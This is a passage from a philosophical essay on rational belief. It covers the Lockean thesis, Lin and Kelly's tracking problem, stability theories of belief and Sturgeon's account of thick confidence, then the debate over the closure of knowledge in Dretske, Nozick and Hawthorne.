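She compares pairs of cases. In one pair, Waltraud wants as many as possible of her three friends at her party. In the first case she believes that two are free only on Saturday and one only on Friday, so she chooses Saturday. In the second she knows that each is free on exactly one of the days but is unsure which. She is 0.7 confident that Franz is free on Saturday, 0.7 that Kunz is free on Friday and 0.6 that Hinz is free on Saturday. Franz and Kunz cancel each other out, so she chooses Saturday because of Hinz. If the first case is reasoning, it is hard to deny that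 the second is too.

Degrees of confidence can also be conclusions. Franz believes that Hinz, Kunz or Waltraud will be his next boss, and that the first two would promote him but Waltraud wouldn't. He becomes 2/3 confident of a promotion. (He must also regard the three as equally likely.)

One could object that these people are reasoning with plain beliefs *about* probabilities. Staffel replies that your confidence in something can differ from what you believe its probability to be. If you know that a coin is biased but not which way, you may be 0.5 confident that it will land heads while believing that the probability of heads is definitely not 0.5. She also cites an experiment by Parsons and Osherson, who found different brain activity when people judged whether an argument was valid and when they judged whether its conclusion was likely. This is weaker support, because the judgements of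 likelihood might still have been plain beliefs about probabilities.

Harman gave a more direct argument against reasoning with degrees of confidence. He held that only explicit attitudes, which the mind represents directly, can take part in reasoning, and that degrees of confidence are merely implicit. On his view, being more confident of one thing than another is roughly having a belief that would be harder to give up. Staffel accepts that reasoning requires explicit attitudes but rejects this account of confidence. Someone can be 0.5 confident that a horse will win without believing either that it will or that it won't, so they have no belief that could be hard or easy to give up.

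She adds that a lower credence can be harder to shift than a higher one. Suppose you have counted the marbles in a jar and know that 90% are red. You are 0.9 confident that the next marble you draw will be red, and you will stay 0.9 confident however many black marbles you draw and put back. You started with no idea of the proportion in a second jar, but you have drawn 18 marbles from it, putting each one back, and all were red. If you treated every proportion as equally likely at first, you should be 0.95 confident that the next marble will be red, but drawing two black marbles would lower that to about 0.86.

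Harman also objected in *Change in View* that conditionalizing is too complicated for people. Someone would need over a billion stored probabilities to be ready for any combination of 30 pieces of evidence. This is a strong objection to the idea that people update all their credences at once, but it has little force against the exam calculation, which uses four credences and doesn't update the rest.

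Reasoning of that kind meets the conditions that Jeffrey's rule leaves out. Your credences about the topics and about Fritz produce the 0.66 because of how they support it. Before you did the sum, you had good grounds for a credence of 0.66 but didn't have the credence. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, makes a similar distinction about probability in general. He proposes, roughly, that we have propositional justification for making our credences obey the laws of probability, rather than that everyone's credences are required to obey them.

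Most people who reason this way don't put numbers on their confidence. The woman is fairly sure that it rained and nearly sure that rain would leave the streets wet, so she becomes fairly sure that they are wet and puts on boots. Sturgeon thinks philosophers have hardly begun to describe how to do this kind of reasoning well. Their theories of defeasible reasoning with beliefs start from everyday practice, but their theories of everyday credence start from a perfect reasoner and measure how far people fall short. He wants rules for credence that apply to one small step at a time and allow for exceptions, as the rule about testimony does for belief.

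## Moving between belief and degrees of confidence

Someone who is fairly sure that the streets are wet usually just believes that they are wet and plans her morning around it, without keeping track of how confident she is. This saves effort, but it serves her well only if reasoning from the belief leads to about the same conclusions as reasoning from her degree of confidence would have.

The simplest account of when a person may move between confidence and belief is the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, who proposed something like it. It holds that believing a proposition is rational exactly when it is rational to have a credence in it at or above some threshold between one half and 1. As the lottery and preface paradoxes show, following the thesis can leave a person with beliefs that can't all be true. Raising the threshold can avoid the paradox for a given lottery, but the paradox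 returns in a lottery with more tickets. Another problem arises with only a few beliefs that are consistent with one another, and no threshold short of certainty removes it.

### Beliefs and confidence that drift apart

A detective knows that exactly one of three people committed a murder. Her credences are 0.55 for the butler, 0.26 for the cook and 0.19 for the gardener, and her threshold for belief is 0.8.

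1. Her credence that it was the butler or the cook is 0.81, so she believes that. She doesn't believe that it was the butler or the gardener, since her credence in that is only 0.74.
2. She learns that the cook was abroad. Together with her belief, this entails that the butler did it.
3. If she conditionalizes on the same news, her credence that the butler did it becomes 0.55 divided by 0.74, which is about 0.74. This is below the threshold, so by the Lockean thesis she shouldn't believe it.

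She should even stop believing that it was the butler or the cook, although the news was compatible with everything she believed.

Konstantin Genin explains the general reason in his survey *Full & Partial Belief*. The detective's credence that it was the butler, given that it wasn't the cook, can never exceed her credence that it was either the cook or the butler. Some of her confidence in the "either-or" claim came from the possibility that the cook did it, and learning that it wasn't the cook removes that possibility. Let x be her credence that neither of them did it, and c her credence that it wasn't the cook. Her credence in the "either-or" claim is 1 − x, and her credence in the butler given that it wasn't the cook is 1 − x/c. Since c is at most 1, x/c is at least x, so the second credence is at most as high as the first.

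Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, describe a stranger case. Three lottery tickets have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of winning, and the threshold for belief is 3/4. You believe of tickets 2 and 3 that each will lose, and suppose you may also believe what follows, that ticket 1 will win. Then you hear that the organisers have withdrawn ticket 3. Ticket 1's probability of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the probability that ticket 2 will lose falls from 3/4 to 2/3, so you lose one of the beliefs from which you concluded that ticket 1 would win. You have to give up that conclusion because of news that made it more probable.

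With a low threshold, learning something you already believe can even reverse another of your beliefs. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and a voter is 0.6 confident that turnout will be high and 0.6 confident that the mayor will win. She thinks there is only a 0.2 chance of both, and she is sure that at least one will happen. When she learns that turnout was high, her credence that the mayor will win drops to 1/3. Her credence that the mayor will lose is now 2/3, so she must believe that he will lose. According to *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023), such reversals can't happen if the threshold is above about 0.62. If two beliefs each have a probability of at least t, they are both true with a probability of at least 2t − 1. After the person learns the first, her credence in the second is therefore at least (2t − 1)/t. This is greater than 1 − t, and so too high for a reversal, whenever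 t² + t is greater than 1, which is true for t above about 0.62.

Requiring less confidence to name a culprit than to clear a suspect solves this case but leads to another problem. Suppose the detective needs 0.8 to clear someone but only 0.6 to name someone. Her two ways of reasoning then agree about the cook's trip abroad, since 0.74 is enough to name the butler. But if she learned that the gardener did it, she would believe that the cook was innocent. If she learned that the gardener didn't do it, her credence in the butler would rise to 0.68, so she would name him and again believe that the cook was innocent. She can see that she will believe this whatever she learns about the gardener, yet the rule doesn't let her believe it now, because her credence in it is 0.74, below the 0.8 she needs to clear someone. Lin and Kelly report that with three or more possibilities, no assignment of thresholds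 below 1 avoids both this problem and the one about the withdrawn ticket.

### Making the two routes agree

Lin and Kelly think these cases undermine the main reason for having beliefs. We wanted to reason with plain propositions and stop consulting the probabilities, but a person who follows the Lockean thesis has to go back to the probabilities whenever she learns something. So they propose a test. There are two routes from a person's old credences to her new beliefs:

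- She forms beliefs from her old credences, and then revises the beliefs in the light of the news.
- She conditionalizes on the news, and then forms beliefs from her new credences.

A person's beliefs track her conditionalizing if revising her beliefs directly leads to the same beliefs as conditionalizing her credences and then deriving beliefs from them, whatever her initial credences and whatever she learns. The direct method must work without consulting the probabilities, so it can't be defined as adopting whatever beliefs the second method produces.

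The AGM model is the obvious candidate for a theory of how to revise beliefs. Its *Preservation* principle requires a person who learns something compatible with her beliefs to keep them all and add what she learned. Its *Inclusion* principle allows her to believe only what follows from her old beliefs together with what she learned.

Lin and Kelly give an example in which Preservation gives the wrong result. You know that at most one of your friends Nogot and Havit owns a Ford. Nogot shows you car keys and a driver's licence, and Havit does nothing. Suppose you are 0.55 confident that Nogot owns a Ford, 0.25 that Havit does and 0.2 that neither does, and so you believe that one of them does. Then you find out that Nogot was only pretending to own one. If you keep your belief, you must conclude that Havit owns a Ford, although he has given you no reason to think so and your confidence that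 he does is now only 0.56. It is more sensible to drop the belief, because you held it mainly because of Nogot's keys. As with the oranges in Sturgeon's fridge, what you should conclude depends on why you held your belief.

Lin and Kelly prove that the conflict is general. They consider questions with at least three possible answers, and rules for forming beliefs that meet four modest conditions:

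- The rule never leads anyone to believe a contradiction.
- For each answer, there is a range of credences, not just certainty, at which a person believes it.
- There is also a range at which she believes only "this answer or that one".
- If she believes an answer, she doesn't lose the belief by moving straight towards certainty in it.

No such rule tracks conditionalization if people revise their beliefs by Preservation and Inclusion, so none does under AGM, which requires both. To see why, suppose that when only two suspects remain, the detective names one if her credence in that person's guilt is above 0.75. Her credences are now 0.436 for the butler, 0.421 for the cook and 0.143 for the gardener.

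1. If she learned that the cook was innocent, her credence in the butler would be 0.753, so she would name him. By Inclusion, his guilt must follow from her present beliefs together with the cook's innocence. So she must already believe that the gardener is innocent.
2. If she learned that the butler was innocent, her credence in the cook would be 0.746, so she wouldn't name anyone.
3. Suppose her present beliefs left it open that the cook did it. On learning that the butler was innocent, she would have to keep her belief in the gardener's innocence, by Preservation, and so name the cook. This contradicts step 2.
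4. So she must already believe that the butler did it, with a credence of only 0.436. If she then learned that the gardener was innocent, she would have to keep this belief with a credence of 0.51.

We can get the same result for almost any pair of credences in the butler and the cook by adjusting the gardener's share. The detective would nearly always have to pick one of the two remaining suspects, however close the credences in them were, which violates the third condition.

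Lin and Kelly give up Preservation. In their method, a person compares the probabilities of the answers with each other, not with a fixed threshold. She rules out an answer if some other answer is, say, more than 2.5 times as probable. With the detective's original credences, the butler is 2.9 times as probable as the gardener but only 2.1 times as probable as the cook, so she rules out only the gardener and believes that it was the butler or the cook. When she learns that the cook was abroad, she rules out the cook too and believes that it was the butler. She reaches the same belief if she updates her credences first and then applies the method, because conditionalization doesn't change the ratio between the butler's probability and the gardener's.

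If she learned instead that the butler was innocent, neither the cook nor the gardener would be 2.5 times as probable as the other, so she would stop believing that the gardener was innocent. You would give up your belief about the Ford in the same way. Once a person has ordered the answers, she can forget their probabilities. With three answers there are only nineteen possible orderings.

This elegantly solves the problem that Lin and Kelly set themselves. But Isaac Levi, who had stated the rule for forming beliefs earlier, rejected it because he found no justification for it in decision theory. It is also unclear why the ratios between the probabilities of different answers should matter to someone who wants to know how likely she is to be right.

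### Belief as confidence that survives news

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, ties belief to high confidence in another way. Roughly, he requires a person's confidence in what she believes to stay above one half whatever she learns, as long as what she learns is compatible with her beliefs. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, explains the details of this view. A proposition is *stable* if a person's confidence in it would stay above one half if she learned anything compatible with it. She believes a stable proposition and everything that follows from it.

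There is a quick way to check for stability. The worst news that is still compatible with a proposition is that either one particular, improbable way for it to be true is the case, or the proposition is false. So a proposition is stable exactly when each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all the possibilities in which it is false put together. Take three possibilities with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

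| Proposition | Credence | Least probable way to be true | Probability of being false | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| The first or second | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| The first or third | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| The second or third | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |

"The first or third" has a higher credence than "the first", but that credence is fragile. If the person learned that it wasn't the first, her credence in "the first or third" would fall from 0.7 to 0.25.

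The stable propositions form a series in which each entails the next, so there is always a strongest one. In the version of the theory that Mierzewski calls the stability rule, a person believes the strongest, which here is "the first". If she learns that it wasn't the first, she can fall back on "the first or second" and conclude that it was the second, in which she now has a credence of 0.75. Her beliefs all follow from one proposition that she thinks more likely true than false, so they can never contradict each other, and she can combine any of them into a further belief.

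The rule can permit belief at surprisingly low confidence. The original detective is 0.55 confident that the butler did it and 0.45 confident that he didn't, so the belief that he did it is stable. We can make the rule stricter by raising the threshold above one half. If credence must stay above 0.8, each way for the proposition to be true has to be more than four times as probable as the proposition's being false, and the detective believes nothing about who did it.

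The stable propositions form a series of fallback positions, so people can use them to revise their beliefs by AGM. But by Lin and Kelly's theorem, the revised beliefs can't always match those the stability rule gives after conditionalization. Suppose the detective's credences are 0.4 for the butler and 0.3 each for the cook and the gardener. Nothing is stable except "one of the three", so she has no belief about who did it. She then learns that the gardener is innocent. By AGM she should now believe only that it was the butler or the cook. But her credence in the butler has risen to 0.57, so by the stability rule she should believe that he did it. This violates Inclusion, not Preservation. The stability rule also has the second of Lin and Kelly's problems. The detective would believe that the cook is innocent whether she learned that the gardener did it or that he didn't, but she doesn't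 believe it now.

Leitgeb's later view, the Humean thesis, deals with the mismatch by requiring only that a person's strongest belief be stable, not that it be the strongest stable proposition. The original detective may therefore believe only that it was the butler or the cook. When she learns about the cook's trip, she may conclude that the butler did it, as AGM recommends, because this is stable too. In Lockean terms, her threshold was 0.81 before the news and must now be no higher than 0.74. Mierzewski finds it unclear why lowering the threshold at that moment should be rational, unless we already think that people should follow AGM, and the change does look ad hoc.

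Mierzewski describes two other ways to respond. The first starts from a person's beliefs and works back to credences. Of all the credences that would produce those beliefs under the stability rule, we choose the most even-handed, by a standard measure. If we conditionalize these credences and then form beliefs from them again, the result always conforms to AGM. So someone who reasons by AGM reasons like a Bayesian who has kept only her beliefs and reconstructs her credences as neutrally as she can. The second keeps the stability rule, drops AGM, and accepts whatever changes of belief come from conditionalizing. Mierzewski's main theorem characterises these changes without using probabilities. But no ordering of the possibilities by plausibility can represent them, and the conditions in the theorem are complicated enough to encode much of the arithmetic of probability. Lin and Kelly's method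 is therefore better for someone who wanted beliefs in order to avoid that arithmetic.

### How finely to divide the possibilities

Under the stability theory, you can't believe of any ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery that it will lose, which many people find troubling. You are 0.99 confident that ticket 17 will lose, but this confidence isn't stable. If you learned that the winner was either ticket 17 or ticket 18, your credence that ticket 17 would lose would drop to one half, and a stable credence must stay above one half. The same applies to every other ticket.

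Now suppose you distinguish only two possibilities, "ticket 17 wins" and "some other ticket wins". The first has a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.99, so the second is stable. You may therefore believe that ticket 17 will lose, even though your evidence and your confidence are the same as before. The news about tickets 17 and 18 can't upset this belief, because you aren't distinguishing ticket 18 from the other tickets.

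The trouble extends beyond lotteries. Suppose the detective is 0.6 confident that the butler did it and 0.4 confident that the cook did, so the butler's guilt is stable. But the butler owned ten knives, and she thinks he was equally likely to use any of them. If she distinguishes the knives, each way for him to be guilty has a probability of 0.06, far less than 0.4, and she may no longer believe that he did it. In general, if a proposition can be true in n equally likely ways, it is stable only if its probability is greater than n/(n + 1). With 100 ways, this is just over 0.99. Almost anything we believe could be true in many ways, so a person who draws fine distinctions will believe very little. Rott (2017) compares Leitgeb's theory with Lin and Kelly's in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* and argues that Leitgeb's may be too sceptical for real life.

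Lin and Kelly's method also depends on how we divide the possibilities, and the results can be worse. With a ratio of 2.5, the detective who doesn't distinguish the knives has no belief about who did it, because 0.6 is only 1.5 times 0.4. If she does distinguish them, the cook is the most probable single answer and more than six times as probable as "the butler with the third knife". She must then rule out all ten answers that involve the butler and believe that the cook did it, even though her credence in that is only 0.4. Lin and Kelly allow for weights that reflect how much an answer commits you to. "The cook did it" is less specific than any answer that names a knife, so we could give it a tenth of the weight, and then she would rule out nobody. But the result then depends largely on the weights, which someone has to choose.

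Lin and Kelly acknowledge that what a person accepts is relative to a question. This has some appeal. Someone wondering whether she can afford a holiday may take it for granted that she won't win the lottery, but if asked which ticket will win, she has no reason to exclude her own. It is hard to accept, though, that a friend could remove her belief about the holiday money just by asking which ticket will win, without telling her anything. We can avoid this problem if beliefs are tools that a person uses for one question at a time, but that is a substantial claim about what beliefs are.

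### Which state is basic

So far the rules have taken credences as given and derived beliefs from them. One explanation of why this is possible is that belief and confidence are the same state. On the confidence-first view, to believe something is just to be confident enough of it, to disbelieve it is to have low enough confidence in it, and to suspend judgement is to be somewhere in the middle. Sturgeon thinks there is something right about this view. For example, it explains why belief and confidence lead to the same actions. Someone who believes that it is raining, and is 0.95 confident of it, takes an umbrella, and it would be odd if two separate states just happened to lead to the same action.

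But Sturgeon gives two objections to the view when it uses exact credences. One is that people often have beliefs or suspend judgement without having any exact credence. The other is that everyday evidence usually doesn't justify an exact credence, even if someone has one. For example, most people have no idea whether there is a foul-smelling vinegar factory in Slough, and suspend judgement. It would be strange for them to be 0.5 confident that there is one, and just as strange to be 0.43 confident.

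The belief-first view tries to explain confidence in terms of belief. Harman did this by appealing to how hard a belief is to give up, but Sturgeon objects that this confuses being in a state with changing it. On another version, being 0.7 confident of rain is believing that rain is 0.7 probable. Sturgeon thinks this version is better than its reputation, partly because it makes sense of reasoning with degrees of confidence. But it still has to explain how a belief about a probability comes to do what confidence characteristically does. If the account includes this role in its description of the belief, it relies on the notion it was meant to explain, and if it doesn't, the states it describes don't work like confidence.

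A third option is that neither state reduces to the other. Julia Staffel takes this view in *Unsettled Thoughts*, and Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, discusses what belief would then be for. Staffel argues that beliefs simplify reasoning by letting us ignore small chances of error. If you are 0.98 confident that the buses are running, you can plan your day as if it were certain. Staffel denies that you must then adjust all your other credences, as you would if you had learned that the buses are running, because that would take far more work than you saved. You can treat it as certain for now that the buses are running and still have a credence of 0.02 that the drivers are on strike, which is slightly incoherent but makes planning much easier.

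This seems a realistic description of how people cope, and it makes it less worrying that the two routes sometimes disagree. If beliefs are shortcuts, we should expect them sometimes to lead to slightly different conclusions from our credences, and we can go back to the credences when a lot is at stake.

Jackson doubts that simplifying is the only role for belief. In a case from Lara Buchak, either Barbara or Jake stole your phone, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. If you have no other evidence, your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91. But you shouldn't blame him, and it seems that you shouldn't believe he did it either. This is a problem for every rule above, because a credence of 0.91 is over the 0.8 threshold, it is ten times the credence in Barbara's guilt, and it is stable, since there are only two possibilities and Jake's guilt is the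 more probable. If a witness had made you 0.91 confident, your credences would be the same, but belief would seem much more reasonable. Staffel agrees that we shouldn't blame people on merely statistical grounds, but suggests that a high credence with better grounds might be enough for blame. That may be right about blame, but the rules would still permit belief in both cases.

As Genin explains, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen draws a different distinction, between belief and acceptance. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, and we don't control it. Accepting something is adopting a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty. Cohen thinks that we should accept what we see follows from what we accept, but that belief carries no such obligation. He compares feelings that arise in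 us to campaign posters that other people stick on our walls. On this view, the author in the preface paradox accepts every claim in the book while he is writing it, and steps out of that role to write the preface. The distinction is useful, and what Staffel describes sounds a good deal like acceptance. But if we adopt Cohen's distinction wholesale, most theories of rational belief turn out to be about something other than belief, and it becomes harder to explain how one person's feelings and policies form a single view of the world.

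### Attraction, repulsion and neutrality

Sturgeon's own theory keeps the idea that belief reduces to confidence, but it also reduces confidence to a stable mixture of three forces. He thinks a claim can attract us, repel us or leave us neutral, each to some degree. He compares this to our attitudes to food, since a dish can also attract us, repel us, leave us indifferent or produce a mixture of these reactions.

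Friedman sets out how a mixture determines a level of confidence. If a person's attraction to a claim is a, her repulsion is r and her neutrality is n, her confidence covers an interval from l to u, where:

l = a / (a + r + n)

u = (a + n) / (a + r + n)

If there is no neutrality, l and u are equal, and she has an exact credence. The more neutrality in the mixture, the wider the interval. The interval depends only on the proportions of the forces, so doubling all three doesn't change it. Sturgeon calls confidence that covers an interval *thick*. Someone who knows only that the chance of rain is between 80% and 90% should have thick confidence from 0.8 to 0.9.

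This distinguishes balanced evidence from a lack of evidence, which a single number does not. Other philosophers have also wanted to make this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a tradition going back to Francis Bacon in which a degree of belief of zero means no conviction either way, rather than certainty that the claim is false.

On Sturgeon's theory, a person believes a claim if her confidence is strong enough, disbelieves it if her confidence is weak enough, and suspends judgement if her confidence is thick enough. He says that neutrality must dominate the mixture when someone suspends judgement. Friedman takes this to mean that there must be more neutrality than attraction and more neutrality than repulsion. As proportions of the whole, the attraction is l, the repulsion is 1 − u and the neutrality is u − l. Since the three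 add up to 1, the interval must be more than one third wide. A few mixtures show how this works:

| Claim | a | r | n | Confidence | Suspended judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a vinegar factory in Slough | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes |
| A coin that is roughly fair will land heads | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | No |
| A coin that is exactly fair will land heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |

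Sturgeon's theory gives a good account of the vinegar factory, but Friedman objects to its verdicts on the coins. If you know that a coin is fair, you are exactly 0.5 confident that it will land heads. You don't believe that it will, and you don't believe that it won't. On Sturgeon's theory you aren't suspending judgement either, so you have no coarse-grained attitude to the question. But surely you can suspend judgement about how a fair coin will land. The theory also implies that a person who knows that she has one of two tickets in a fair lottery can't suspend judgement about whether she will win. It almost excludes suspended judgement from the middle of the confidence scale, where the confidence-first view put it.

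Sturgeon argues that a person who is 50% sure of rain has taken a stand rather than suspended judgement, endorsing rain in half of the possibilities she recognises and rejecting it in the other half. Friedman answers that recognising some possibilities with rain and some without it is a good description of having an open mind. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus recommended suspending judgement when the considerations on both sides are equally strong, and a credence of 0.5 is often appropriate in exactly those cases. The same problem arises if one religious agnostic thinks the chance that God exists is exactly 50%, while another has only a vague and wide range of confidence. Both say "I don't know", neither prays, and neither is closer to belief than the other. It is hard to see why only the second should count as an agnostic.

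Friedman mentions that the theory could be repaired by saying that people suspend judgement when neither attraction nor repulsion dominates. Confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 would then qualify, and so would confidence of exactly 0.5, since the two forces are equal. But Friedman doubts, with good reason, that Sturgeon would accept this change, because a person could then suspend judgement without any neutrality, the force that was supposed to explain suspended judgement.

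Friedman's objection seems right, and it is also a problem for the confidence-first view, since people can suspend judgement with an exact middling credence, as about the coin, or with no exact credence, as about the factory. In both cases, someone has considered a question and left it open. If that is what they have in common, neither a number nor an interval is enough to tell us whether a person is suspending judgement, because someone could have either without having considered the question.

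## Whether what is known to follow from knowledge is itself known

A person can be very confident, with excellent grounds, that her lottery ticket will lose, and still not know that it will. So we can't tell whether knowledge passes from premises to conclusions just from an account of how confidence does. Suppose someone knows that it rained in the night, and that if it rained the streets are wet. It seems she can come to know that the streets are wet just by putting these facts together. The principle that this always works is called the closure of knowledge. Dretske (2014) points out in *The Case against Closure* that this principle is stronger than modus ponens, because it guarantees that she knows the conclusion and not just that the conclusion is true.

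### Stating the principle

The crudest version of the closure principle is that if someone knows p, and p entails q, then she knows q. This is false. If the axioms of arithmetic entail Fermat's Last Theorem, then the principle implies that everyone who knew the axioms in 1900 also knew the theorem, almost a century before anyone proved it.

Requiring her also to know that p entails q would not be enough, because she might know both p and the entailment and never have inferred q. Someone might know that it is Sunday, and that the shop is shut if it is Sunday, but set off for the shop anyway.

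Names cause a subtler problem. In *The Case for Closure*, Hawthorne (2014) imagines that one reliable person tells you that Fred Paderevski is Bob's brother, and another tells you that Ivan is Fred Paderevski's father. You don't realise that they are talking about the same Fred. From the second report, you work out that if Fred is Bob's brother, then Ivan is Bob's father. Many philosophers would say that you know both this conditional and that Fred is Bob's brother. But you can't conclude that Ivan is Bob's father, because for all you know there are two Freds.

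Hawthorne therefore adopts a version, close to Timothy Williamson's, that requires the person to actually deduce the conclusion. If someone knows p, competently deduces q from p and so believes q, and still knows p throughout, then she knows q. In the Paderevski case no competent deduction is available. The principle covers only deductions from a single premise, because small risks of error add up over many premises. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that they can add up even with one.

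### How the sceptic uses closure

Imagine a brain that someone keeps alive in a vat and stimulates so that it has exactly the experiences you are having now. If you have hands, you aren't a handless brain in a vat. The sceptic argues:

1. If you know that you have hands, you can deduce, and so come to know, that you aren't a handless brain in a vat.
2. You can't know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, because everything would seem the same to you if you were.
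3. So you don't know that you have hands.

The sceptic's first premise depends on closure. G. E. Moore accepted this premise but argued that since we know that we have hands, we also know that we aren't being deceived in this way. Dretske and Robert Nozick agree with Moore that you know you have hands, and with the sceptic that you don't know you aren't a brain in a vat. They can hold both views because they reject closure.

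### The zebra and the painted mule

Dretske's best-known example, from 1970, is less exotic. You are at the zoo, looking at striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". Surely you know that they are zebras. If they are zebras, then they aren't mules painted to look like zebras. But your evidence is how they look, and painted mules would look the same. Dretske concludes that you know they are zebras but not that they aren't painted mules, even if you see that the second follows from the first.

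Dretske calls consequences like this "heavyweight". A boy who looks into a jar can see that there are cookies in it, and so that it isn't empty. He knows that real cookies aren't figments of his mind, but he can't see that the ones in the jar aren't figments. Dretske argues that other sources of knowledge have the same limit. A meter that reads 5 indicates that the quantity is 5 units, but it doesn't indicate that the quantity isn't really 2 units that the meter is misreading as 5. You may remember having granola for breakfast, but you don't remember that the past is real. So if closure holds, you must have some other way of knowing these heavyweight consequences before you can know anything ordinary. Dretske can't find one, and he thinks giving up closure is better than giving up ordinary knowledge.

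The zebra is a weaker example against closure than it looks, because a zoo visitor's evidence includes more than the animals' stripes. Duncan Pritchard, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), notes that a normal visitor also knows that disguising mules would be expensive, would bring the zoo little benefit and would be easy to expose. So she has evidence that they aren't painted mules, though not from looking at them. Dretske would answer that this only makes the trick improbable, which isn't enough for her to know that it hasn't happened, as lotteries show. But then it is hard to see how she knows that they are zebras. Background knowledge doesn't help her rule out being a brain in a vat, because all of it came through the experiences that the sceptic questions, so the argument against closure is strongest where the sceptic's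 argument is also strongest.

Dretske also compares knowledge with regret. Tom regrets drinking three martinis and knows that this entails that he drank something, but he doesn't regret drinking something. Turri, in *An Open and Shut Case*, considers this the best kind of argument against closure, because being happy, angry or surprised that something is so isn't closed either, and we need a special reason to treat knowledge differently. There does seem to be one, since deduction is one of our main ways of acquiring knowledge and nobody thinks it is a way of acquiring regrets.

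### Nozick's sensitivity condition

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick derived the failure of closure from an account of knowledge. He held that someone knows p only if her belief is sensitive to whether p is true, meaning that she wouldn't believe p if it were false. This explains why the ticket-holder doesn't know that her ticket will lose, since she would still believe it would lose if it were going to win.

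To apply the condition, we consider the situations in which p is false that are otherwise as much like the actual one as possible.

1. Suppose you didn't have hands. The most similar situations are ones in which you lost them in an accident, and you would have noticed. You wouldn't believe that you had hands, so your actual belief is sensitive.
2. Suppose you were a handless brain in a vat. You would have the same experiences as now, and you would still believe that you weren't one. So your belief that you aren't a handless brain in a vat isn't sensitive.
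3. You can competently deduce that you aren't a handless brain in a vat from the fact that you have hands.
4. So if you know that you have hands, there is something you can competently deduce from your knowledge without coming to know it.

This can happen whenever p entails q but q does not entail p. If q is false in a situation, p is false there too, but q may still be true in all the situations most like ours in which p is false. The two beliefs are then tested in different situations, and the test for q may be much harder.

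Dretske's own condition is similar, but it concerns a person's reasons instead of her belief. She must have reasons she wouldn't have unless p were true. He accepts that this leaves us with little knowledge of the future. On Monday he would say that he knows he plans to be in his office on Wednesday, but not that he knows he will be there, because he would have the same reasons even if an accident on Tuesday were going to stop him.

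### The red barn

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle*, philosophers defend conditions like Nozick's largely by showing that these conditions fit our judgements about knowledge better than rival accounts do. A case where they fit badly therefore matters a good deal, and Saul Kripke found one. Suppose you are driving through a district full of fake barns, which look real from the road. None of the fakes is red. You happen to look at a real barn, which is red.

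- You believe that it is a red barn. If it weren't, it would be a barn of another colour or a fake, and no fake is red. You wouldn't believe that it was a red barn, so this belief is sensitive.
- You believe that it is a barn. If it weren't, it would probably be a fake, and you would still believe that it was a barn. So this belief isn't sensitive.

Nozick's condition therefore allows you to know that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn. Dretske admits that this is embarrassing even for someone who denies closure, since nobody thinks that "It is a barn" is a heavyweight consequence of "It is a red barn".

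Dretske thinks his own account avoids this problem, because it asks which feature of your evidence causes your belief. If you believe that it is a barn because it looks like a red barn, you know that it is a barn, since nothing there would look like a red barn without being a barn. If you would have believed it whatever the colour, you don't know. This verdict on the barn is sensible, but Hawthorne shows that the problem recurs in other cases. Suppose you eat a modest piece of salmon, know that you have eaten less than one pound, and infer that you have eaten less than 14 pounds. Suppose also that eating more than 14 pounds would make you hallucinate that you had eaten very little. You might then have had the same reasons for your belief, so on Dretske's account you know that you ate less than one pound but not that you ate less than 14.

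Hawthorne's other main argument uses the principle that if someone knows two things together, she can come to know either of them by itself. He calls this Distribution and illustrates the argument with a glass of wine, but it works equally well at the zoo:

1. You know that the animal is a zebra.
2. "It is a zebra" is true in exactly the same situations as "It is a zebra and not a painted mule". So your reasons pass Dretske's test for the second if they pass it for the first.
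3. So you can know that it is a zebra and not a painted mule.
4. By Distribution, you can know that it isn't a painted mule.

Dretske has to reject Distribution to avoid the conclusion, and he does. He agrees that this is a significant drawback, but thinks the alternatives are worse. Rejecting Distribution is much harder to accept than his original claim. It seemed possible that evidence that an animal is a zebra might not bear on every remote way of being fooled, but it is hard to imagine knowing that something is a zebra and not a painted mule while being unable to know that it isn't a painted mule.

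### Saying it aloud

Most philosophers find it absurd to say "I know that I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat". Keith DeRose called such statements "abominable conjunctions". Dretske agrees that they sound ridiculous but thinks they can be true. He compares "The refrigerator is empty, but it has lots of things in it". This is true if the refrigerator contains only air, since gas molecules are things. It sounds ridiculous because someone who calls a refrigerator empty leads us to ignore gas molecules. In the same way, someone who claims to know that she has hands leads us to ignore brains in vats.

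Hawthorne replies that the oddness extends beyond what we say to what we believe. If we think that someone knew p and deduced q from it, we believe that she knows q, rather than merely avoiding saying that she doesn't. He adds that if people should assert only what they know, Dretske's view would have us behave like Carroll's Tortoise. A person would assert that she has hands, agree that it follows that she isn't a handless brain in a vat, and refuse to assert that she isn't one.

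Williamson and Hawthorne also appeal to the idea that deduction is a way of extending our knowledge. Turri thinks that this supports something weaker than closure, just as saving prudently is generally a way to retire comfortably even though some prudent savers retire poor. This is a fair criticism of the argument taken by itself. But those who deny closure still have to say which deductions are the exceptions, and the barn and salmon examples suggest that neither Nozick nor Dretske has identified them correctly.

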